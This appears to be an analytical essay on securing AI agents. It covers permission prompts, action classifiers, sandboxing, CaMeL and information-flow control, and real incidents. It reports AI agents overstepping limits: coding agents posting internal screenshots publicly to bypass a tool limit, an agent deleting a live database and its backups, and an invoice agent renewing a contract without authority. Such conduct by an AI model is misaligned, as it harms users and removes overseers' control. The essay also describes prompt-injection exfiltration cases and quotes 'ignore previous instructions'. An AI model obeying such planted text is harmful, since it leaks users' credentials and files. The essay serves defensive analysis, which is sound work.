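Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This is a sensible test for choosing a default, because most people will use the default. But it is a low standard for safety if the average user stops only one dangerous command in seven.

Whether a classifier improves safety depends on what the user would otherwise do. For the quarter of sessions that ran with no prompts, almost any competent classifier is an improvement. In its March post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every command carefully. If such a person caught 95% of dangerous commands (a hypothetical figure), a classifier that caught 89% would let through more than twice as many.

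A classifier also changes how people use the agent, because they can leave it unattended and give it more work. In the study, people let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so the classifier's advantage would disappear if the extra work led to eight times as many dangerous attempts. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase, but agents that run all night could eventually get closer.

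Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This is some evidence that auto mode's advantage carries over to real work, but the two groups may not be comparable, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs.

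The flagging could also distort the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm, and the system flagged all ten. If it flagged 159 sessions in total in manual mode and 417 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic would need to publish the harm rate across all sessions to rule this out.

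Willison accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. This matters most for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can reuse whatever the classifier misses, while inattentive people don't all make the same mistake at once.

The study also supports the third premise of the case against agents, that existing safeguards leave gaps. If its result holds even roughly for real users, then for about a year and a half after a leading coding agent's release, the agent's standard protection stopped only a small share of dangerous commands. Auto mode has since narrowed that gap considerably.

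### Where human judgement still helps

People are most useful as reviewers when they are judging whether the agent is doing what they want. They review a plan once, before the agent has changed anything, and it describes the job in ordinary language. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and explore but normally cannot edit the project until the user approves. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, although many rejections were probably about quality rather than danger. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

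Plans also address the classifier's main weakness, working out what the user has agreed to. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that even a perfect model could not settle some of these questions alone. If a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent. But approving a plan does not force the agent to follow it, so something still has to check its later actions.

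Reviewing rare, irreversible actions is another good use of a person's attention. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how rare the requests could be. Of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agents, 720 would have needed approval in manual mode. Auto-review refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those, which left three for a person. A person with three requests has time to read them, especially if each explains what the action will do and whether it is reversible.

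Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. These reviews work better when the reviewer can see exactly what will change. In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without scrutiny. This correlation doesn't prove that the comparisons made developers more careful, but they are more useful to a reviewer than the name of a script.

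## Whether system design can limit the harm when the model fails

A permission prompt works only if a person judges the action correctly, and an action classifier works only if a model does. A system-level defence needs neither judgement, because the software around the model enforces fixed limits whatever the model outputs. If engineers could choose those limits well enough, an agent could follow the instructions in every hostile email it read and still do little damage. The third premise, that existing safeguards leave gaps, would be false for any agent built that way.

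### A guarantee and a low attack success rate

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that models will stay vulnerable and ask which agents people can safely build anyway. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. With $s$, $u$ and $d$ again standing for the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched content, such a guarantee has this form:

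$$\text{for every possible } d,\quad a \in A(s,u)$$

Here $a$ is any action the software carries out, and $A(s,u)$ is a set of permitted actions that does not depend on what $d$ contains.

An attack success rate counts failures only among the values of $d$ that testers tried. For example, some developers repeat the user's request after each piece of fetched text to keep the model on task. *CapLite* (2026) reports that 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) still succeeded against agents with this protection. A guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if the software that enforces $A$ works and $A$ contains nothing harmful.

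Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the file holding the colleague's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training against planted text didn't help because the instructions came from the user, but blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the theft every time.

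### Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

Claude Code has an optional boundary of this kind. Inside its sandbox, the operating system lets the agent's commands read files but write only within the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, since most commands inside it need no approval. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen. The user can make that folder read-only, or let the agent write to it without deleting anything. A hijacked agent could still ruin any file it can write to.

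Short-lived credentials limit what an agent, or someone who steals its login, can do in other systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving each task a token that records the task's purpose and who requested it. The agent's software then exchanges the token for a credential that works for only one service and soon expires. Someone who steals that credential can still do anything it permits until it expires, so its scope matters as much as its lifetime.

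OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, so a payment cap would not stop it, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. Requiring separate approval for new commitments would catch this, whether the agent had overreached or been hijacked.

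Network limits usually rely on a proxy, a program that allows outgoing connections only to a list of approved addresses. Such limits fail when engineers leave another route open. In November 2025, Willison described a case in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The tool refused to open certain protected files, but the agent could print them with a shell command. Its browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anybody can create a page that records incoming requests. An attacker could collect the user's cloud keys through that permitted connection.

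### How an approved address leaked files

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a subtler flaw in Cowork in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of the product. A file in the user's chosen folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the approved list. Cowork cannot work without access to that address. The attacker could then download the files from the account.

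The virtual machine had worked as designed, but $A$ contained a harmful action that Anthropic's engineers had not noticed. Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows every function available there, including uploads to strangers' accounts. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry that machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key.

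Many other services have the same problem. An agent may need GitHub to read documentation, but anyone can open a GitHub account and receive files there. A safe rule therefore has to specify which account and function the agent may use, as well as the address. PromptArmor also says that the underlying flaw in Claude's code environment was already known when Cowork launched, so in this case a lack of research does little to explain why it had not been fixed.

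### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the clearest example of a hard limit in a mass-market product. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The setting also disables agent mode, the Deep Research feature and file downloads, and restricts images from the web.

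In its help page *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI describes the remaining risks and does not promise that exfiltration is impossible. Hostile text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file. Codex keeps its existing network access. In workplaces that manage their own settings, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every connected app, and an app that can write to a shared document can leak data to anyone who reads that document. Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat.

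Lockdown Mode is optional because it removes much of what people want from an agent. On personal accounts, it disables the shopping and personal finance features and blocks some actions in connected apps. OpenAI says most users do not need it, but some might, such as executives and security teams. Lockdown Mode therefore protects ChatGPT largely by turning it back into a chat assistant. It shows that a company can give ordinary users a firm limit, but it is weak evidence that one can do so while the agent keeps acting for them.

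### Limiting combinations of powers

A less drastic approach is to remove only the combinations of powers that make prompt injection dangerous. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
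- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An email agent has all three if it reads strangers' messages (A), searches the inbox (B) and sends replies (C). Its developer could remove A by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict C, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person approve each draft. An agent's powers can also change during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

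Property C is broader than the trifecta's external communication, so the rule also covers a hijacked agent that deletes files or moves money. One weakness of the rule is that an agent with A and C can still harm strangers without any private data, for example by sending spam or false reports. Another is that many popular uses need all three properties. Meta's own agent, Muse, can link to a user's email and buy things. Meta says an agent that needs all three should at least have human approval or another reliable check, but human approval is often unreliable.

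Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns for keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. Each still leaves an attacker some influence, though usually much less than control of the agent.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Almost nothing, if it arrives in the results |
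| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text without tools | Corrupt a value that a tool later uses |
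| Code-then-execute | The model writes its plan as a program | Corrupt a value that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search made before the removal |

With map-reduce, for example, an agent could collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent open other files or email a stranger. However, developers must know roughly what the agent will do, so none of these patterns suits an assistant meant to handle any request.

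### CaMeL, worked through one email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds a check on every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful example with a three-line plan. In a slightly adapted version, the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the team's message channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

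The planning model reads this request and nothing else. It writes a program:

```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and stores them as `messages` without showing them to the planning model. It then passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter also attaches a record to every value of where it came from and who may read it. The sentence about the meeting came from the user, and the address came from the channel through the quarantined model.

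Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls a short function called a policy. The policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, then returns "allow" or "deny". A cautious policy might accept a recipient's address only if it came from the user or the user's contacts.

An attacker might post in the channel that Bob has a new address and add an instruction to forward the user's last ten emails there. The instruction fails because the program has no line that opens the inbox, and text in the channel cannot add one. The quarantined model may well return the false address as Bob's, but the interpreter then blocks the message because the address came from the channel.

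But Bob's real address would have come from the same channel with the same record, so the policy would block it too. The software could ask the user to confirm the address, but the user would have to know which one was right.

In 2025 results on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, judge it far more secure on that benchmark than filtering tools or marking untrusted text. The loss in task completion can be larger than seven percentage points. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put it at up to 30% for CaMeL and similar designs.

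Later work has tried to repair particular weaknesses. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can run for an hour and then fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before anything runs. They turn it into a diagram of every path the program could take and test each path against rules such as this one:

$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

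When the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. If a path in the program breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries again. *CapLite* adapts this kind of protection to small models without relying on them to write the security rules.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data gets one label for trust and another for secrecy. When the agent derives new data $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the software combines their labels with an operation called a join:

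$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The join keeps the more restrictive label. Trusted and untrusted data together make untrusted data, and public and secret data together make secret data. A finer secrecy label lists the people who may read something, and the join then keeps only those on both lists:

$$\{\text{user, manager, Ana}\} \cap \{\text{user, manager, Raj}\} = \{\text{user, manager}\}$$

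Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that cover most practical cases. One permits an action if the agent decided on it before any untrusted text could influence the decision. The other permits a message if every recipient is allowed to read all the data in it. Under the second policy, an agent summarising emails on a project could send the summary to the manager, who is allowed to read every email, but a planted instruction could not make it send the summary to an attacker.

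Labels tend to become stricter as the agent works. If the agent also reads a letter that only the user may see, the second policy will no longer let it write to the manager, even if the summary never mentions the letter. The software cannot determine which inputs influenced which words, so it treats every word as influenced by all of them. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted results in hidden variables, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can read a variable and change its plan, but doing so places tighter limits on what it may do next.

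With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from enforcing the labels. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. Both models are now old, but the larger gain with o1 suggests that better reasoning helps an agent work within the policies.

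Kolluri and colleagues object that the usual comparisons make these systems look worse than they are. Researchers test the protected agent without human help but treat the unprotected agent as if a person had approved all its actions. The team proposes also counting the approvals each agent needs. Basic information-flow control cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The team's own planner, Prudentia, knows the policies in advance and needed up to 1.9 times fewer.

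Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This fits the evidence that people pay more attention to rare requests, but it makes a careless approval more dangerous, because a user who endorses the email without noticing a hostile eleventh item authorises that item as well.

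### What the limits cost

Somebody has to write the policies, and a simple rule can be both too strict and too lax. Xiang and colleagues examine the rule that CaMeL uses for payments in AgentDojo. Roughly, the recipient must come from the user's request and be allowed to see the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details are in the bill. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a named shop, the agent may look up the price online, where a hostile page can inflate it. The rule allows that payment because Joe is the right recipient. The stricter rule from *CaMeLoT* would block the inflated payment, but it would also block an honest one based on the same kind of search.

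Plans made in advance also work badly for some jobs. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fetch sales figures from a service whose address has changed. A fixed plan keeps calling the old address, whereas a useful agent would read the error message and adapt. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each failed test determines what to look at next. A plan can include branches for a few expected problems, but an attacker who controls an error message may be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

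Benchmarks probably understate this drawback. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy, so a design that failed all six and completed everything else would score 94%. Such tasks could make up a far larger share of a programmer's ordinary work. Xiang and colleagues would let untrusted results influence the plan, but have a model review each proposed change in a restricted format that excludes the raw text. They accept that this leaves the system without a complete formal guarantee.

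These designs also have smaller drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than simpler defences, because the model must write a program, sometimes repair it, and call the quarantined model along the way. Isolation can also hinder defenders. Cowork's virtual machine keeps out a company's own security software, so administrators have to rely on activity logs they can export afterwards.

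### Attacks that stay within the limits

An attacker can do harm without changing the agent's plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient or open another file, but it can change what the email says. The boss might receive an insult, a false meeting time or a link to a fraudulent website from the user's address. A policy could allow only trusted text in the email's body, but then the agent could not send a summary of anything untrusted.

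Security guarantees can also fail when one agent passes a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The first agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and the second coordinated the work. Both treated the instruction as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the request as its user's instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

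In wider tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own. Even at 0.2%, the guarantee had a hole that an attacker could look for. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the hole by sending instructions and data between agents separately, which reduced the rate to 0.0%. This made the agents somewhat less useful, though the strongest models lost only a little.

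Most of these designs also trust the tool descriptions the model reads, so an attacker who controls one connector can plant instructions there. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup tool whose description includes an instruction to email account information to a certain address before any transfer. The agent may obey even if it never uses the backup tool. Two system-level defences, Progent and DRIFT, reduced such attacks but still let many through. The test was severe, with about 40% of the tools poisoned, and it did not include CaMeL. But CaMeL's planning model reads tool descriptions too. It also treats the user's request as trusted, so it would not have been designed to stop the attack that Anthropic's researcher got a colleague to paste.

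Some recent papers try to define a secure agent precisely. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions: the agent pursues an authorised goal, each action serves that goal, instructions come from an authenticated source, and data flows only where permissions allow. Checking all four requires knowing which input caused an action, and nobody can reliably read that from a neural network. CaMeL partly avoids the problem because its planning model receives so little input that an action has few possible causes.

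*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and limits but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the copy would not. For example, an assistant may be allowed to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. It is still secure if planted text makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking. It is not secure if the text also makes it send a password reset code, which the copy would not disclose.

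Dongol used proof-checking software to prove that an agent meets this standard if the agent's software withdraws every tool an attacker could exploit before the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers only one tool call. If the software withdraws the sending tool even a moment after the agent reads a hostile email, the agent can leak data in between. A planted instruction can also send private data if the software treats the user's approval of one reply as permission to send the next email, whatever it contains.

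This standard doesn't measure usefulness, since an agent that isn't allowed to do anything would meet it. It also doesn't cover attacks that cause damage without leaking anything, or agents whose model chooses each step as the task proceeds. Many commercial agents work this way, so the proof applies to them only if developers rebuild them around fixed plans.

### Which designs have reached products

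The older techniques are in wide use. Anthropic and Meta both use virtual machines to contain their agents. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict network access to a list of approved sites. The rule on which addresses Claude's web tool may open is a small limit of the same kind. Short-lived credentials are standard elsewhere in computing, but a proposed internet standard for agents' credentials is still a draft.

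CaMeL and FIDES are mainly research systems, although Microsoft has published code for FIDES that developers can try. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that Codex, Anthropic's computer use and GitHub Copilot relied on human confirmation before consequential actions and lacked the information to determine when it was unnecessary. Codex and Claude Code have since moved towards action classifiers, which are easier to add to an existing agent than a new way of planning. It is unclear whether any company has built CaMeL or full information-flow control into a widely used agent.

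The third premise therefore holds more firmly for some agents than for others. A coding agent that works on one project, with no network access and no valuable credentials, can be badly wrong or fully hijacked and still do little harm outside that project. Developers can isolate an agent this way with commercially available techniques. A sandbox helps much less with a personal agent that reads and answers strangers' emails, because an attacker can act through the mailbox and payment service that the user has deliberately connected. Limiting that harm requires software that tracks data from the hostile message to the agent's action, which companies have barely begun to deploy.

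## What attacks and losses outside the laboratory show

Some real losses have appeared, but criminals caused most of them in more familiar ways than by hijacking agents. Many agents now have access to mailboxes, code and payment cards, and researchers have published working attacks on most of the leading products. If security were far behind, one would expect reports of thieves emptying accounts through hijacked agents, much as banks report card fraud.

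### From plausible threats to recorded incidents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a yearly review of AI agent security. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* compares the 2025 and 2026 editions. The earlier edition listed plausible threats, while the later one, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, cites catalogued software flaws, vendors' advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk.

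That is a real change in one year, but a flaw can exist without anyone having suffered a loss from it. Among the projects OWASP tracked, the workflow tool n8n had the most security advisories (57), followed by Claude Code (22). An advisory is a notice to users about a flaw, often with its repair, so developers who look hard for flaws can publish more advisories than careless ones.

The headline claim about prompt injection is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on a count of risk categories. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, but a technique can appear in six categories and still cause few of the actual losses. Counting the entries in OWASP's incident round-ups would not show prompt injection's share of losses either, because the round-ups include both documented exploits and research findings (OWASP, 2025).

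PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, a list kept by a company that sells AI security, has enough detail to separate the two. It has 43 entries from June to 21 October 2026. Judging by their short summaries, they divide roughly like this:

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws and demonstrations with no reported victim | 26 |
| Attacks by outsiders | 9 |
| Harm or rule-breaking by AI systems with no outside attacker | 8 |

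The last group includes the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. It also includes coding agents posting more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages to get around a limit in their tools.

Attackers fooled an AI system in only two of the nine attacks. In one, malicious software packages carried text meant to mislead AI tools that scan for malware. In the other, attackers asked Meta's account recovery chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to their own email addresses, and it did so without checking who owned the accounts. They took over as many as 20,225 accounts. The chatbot was a confused deputy, and ordinary code that required proof of ownership would have stopped the attack whatever the model wrote. The Instagram case is good evidence that companies leave known defences unused.

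The other seven attacks relied on stolen keys and login tokens, malicious packages, or flaws in server software. They targeted the software around AI models and would have worked much the same way even if the models had been immune to prompt injection.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The best-documented case of this kind is the attack on LiteLLM, a free Python package that passes requests from other programs to models from many companies. Several popular frameworks for building agents depend on it. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install packages.

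LiteLLM's automated release process used Trivy, an open-source security scanner that attackers had already compromised. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy. With that access, the attackers could publish straight to PyPI and bypass the project's normal checks. When a program loaded the package, the malware searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that resembled the project's own.

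Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* and Help Net Security both say about three hours, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI's download data, which found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The shorter period is more likely because the project's account roughly matches the download data.

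The number of victims is unknown. Automated build systems can download the same package many times, so the 47,000 downloads could have come from far fewer organisations. Snyk reports that LiteLLM normally has about 3.4 million downloads a day, or roughly 109,000 in 46 minutes. On that estimate, about 43% of the copies downloaded in that time were malicious.

Developers could protect themselves simply by "pinning" LiteLLM, which means naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, was unaffected because it pinned its components. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

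Luck also helped people discover the attack. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, they noticed it because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself and crash the machine. Without that bug, the malware might have gone on collecting passwords for much longer.

The attack did not require any model to obey a planted instruction. Help Net Security writes that users downloaded an "autonomous attack bot" called hackerbot-claw, but LiteLLM and OSV both describe a credential stealer. Help Net Security also reports that this bot stole the publishing token without human direction, while Snyk attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Even if an AI agent did carry out the attack, it exploited a weakness in an ordinary software supply chain.

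Agents still made the consequences worse, because the software that connects them to models tends to hold valuable keys. A sandbox with few credentials and a short list of permitted addresses limits what a hijacked agent can do, and it would have limited this theft too.

LiteLLM responded by rebuilding its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. PointGuard AI reports that in October attackers used tokens stolen from maintainers to publish another malicious version. Engineers have known about supply-chain attacks for many years and still struggle to prevent them, so the LiteLLM case is a poor example of a problem that agents created.

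### Prompt injection on the public web

Incident lists miss failed attacks, so it helps to look for attempts too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

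Of 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, 9,676 contained a real injection, or about one in 124,000. Searches on two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections, but these searches targeted suspicious phrases, so their results cannot be used to calculate a rate.

Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. The commonest kind told the AI system to produce rubbish, such as a list of random numbers, and many were website owners' attempts to keep AI systems from copying their content. Some of the rest had a commercial motive:

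| Aim of the injection | Number |
|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce rubbish | 8,469 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 |
| Obtain secret data | 13 |

The table leaves out some smaller and vaguer aims, and a single injection can have several aims. Of the 13 injections aimed at secret data, nine targeted only the developer's standing instructions.

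Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages. Small open models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of runs, and commercial closed models did so in 0.6% (5 of 800). These models had no tools, so the test is only a rough guide to how agents would behave.

Google did a similar search of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that most injections were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or efforts to keep AI systems away. The few designed to steal data looked like experiments, and hardly any used the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year, but Google did not publish the underlying counts.

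Security companies have also published sightings. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports Forcepoint's results alongside Google's, and *Fooling AI Agents* comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products. Their sightings confirm that people plant prompt injections on live websites, but how often this happens matters more.

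### How many thefts to expect

These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much theft to expect. OpenAI's agents had 35 million weekly users at the end of September 2026. Suppose each user's agent reads 100 web pages a week, which is an invented figure, and meets injections as often as they occur in Common Crawl. The number of attempts to obtain secret data that all these agents would meet in a week is:

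$$35{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times \frac{9{,}676}{1.2\ \text{billion}} \times \frac{13}{15{,}387} \approx 24$$

If agents obeyed 0.6% of the 24 malicious instructions a week among these 35 million people, one attack would succeed about every seven weeks. Even if agents obeyed all 24, most of the attacks would reveal only a developer's instructions. Losses on this scale would be almost invisible, so the lack of visible losses is weak evidence that the defences work.

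The estimate could be far too low. A keyword search finds clumsy attacks but misses those that pass as ordinary text, which a skilled attacker would write. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for similar reasons. Common Crawl also leaves out emails, private documents and most social media, where an attacker can choose a particular victim. On the other hand, agents probably spend much of their time on popular websites, where the team found lower rates of injection.

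The number of successful attacks could also rise quickly without any change in the agents. If thieves planted a thousand times as many injections of this kind, there would be about 24,000 attempts a week and, at the same 0.6% success rate, about 150 would succeed.

### What criminals do instead

Criminals target agents mostly as a source of credentials, which they can steal without tricking a model. PointGuard AI lists several families of malware that now collect coding agents' login tokens and connector settings from infected computers. A fake tool for Codex users, with over 29,000 downloads a week, stole login tokens for a month. In October, thieves took model providers' keys from about 1.4% of the users of OpenCode Console, a service for a coding agent, and some victims found charges of more than $1,000 the next morning.

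The clearest sign that people are building tools for prompt injection comes from marketing, where Google found one elaborate injection that seemed to come from an automated program for improving websites' search rankings. Misleading a shopping agent with such an injection costs little and is less likely to lead to arrest than stealing from the agent's user.

Criminals also use agents to attack other people. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used them to automate more than 100 attacks and compromise 27 organisations. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT in a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. These losses are serious, but they are evidence about the misuse of AI models, since the victims would have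 been just as exposed if they had never installed an agent.

A November 2026 warning from India is harder to classify. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CERT-In, the government's cyber security agency, had seen attackers abuse trusted business processes to trigger payments. "AI-assisted" describes the attackers' methods, so the warning isn't evidence that anybody hijacked a bank's agent. But a hijacked payment agent would cause much the same kind of loss, and investigators may find it increasingly hard to tell the two kinds of attack apart.

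### Surveys by companies that sell security

Much of the case for a gap rests on surveys and counts, not losses. In the Cisco report that Trent cites, only 29% of organisations felt prepared to secure their agents. Help Net Security cites IBM data in which 37% had a policy for detecting "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without approval).

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* comes closer to measuring harm, since it collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. However, whether 188 is alarming or trivial depends on how many agents were deployed, which a collection of known cases cannot show.

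Cisco, IBM and Cyera all sell security products, including Cyera's Agent Guardian. Many organisations are probably unprepared, but these companies gain when customers feel unprepared, and that affects which questions the companies ask and which answers they publicise. A figure such as losses per thousand agents per year would be much more useful. Card companies calculate fraud as a share of spending, and the companies that run shopping agents could presumably do the same.

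### Willison's prediction

In 2025 Willison remarked that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, and that still seems to be true. The nearest figure in PointGuard AI's list for 2026 is $2 million, the asking price for credentials taken from the web hosting company Vercel in April. The attackers used a stolen login from Context AI, whose tool had permission to reach almost everything in a Vercel account. The tool's excessive permissions made the theft possible, but the attackers did not need to hijack an agent.

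His prediction of a Challenger-scale disaster involving coding agents in 2026 will probably prove wrong, since less than a month of the year is left. The year did have bad incidents. In April a Cursor agent running Claude deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. The LiteLLM compromise reached many more organisations, and the Hugging Face break-in was stranger than either. But the loss of Challenger grounded the space shuttle for more than two and a half years, whereas Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all gave more people access to their agents in the months after the Hugging Face break-in.

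The comparison with Challenger was partly about how success can mislead. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, although engineers had found damage to the kind of booster seal that later failed. By the formula used earlier for a test with no successful attacks, 24 safe flights rule out only failure rates above about 12%. Agents have completed far more runs, but very few of those involved a competent attacker, so they are little evidence of how agents would fare against one.

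### Why losses have been limited

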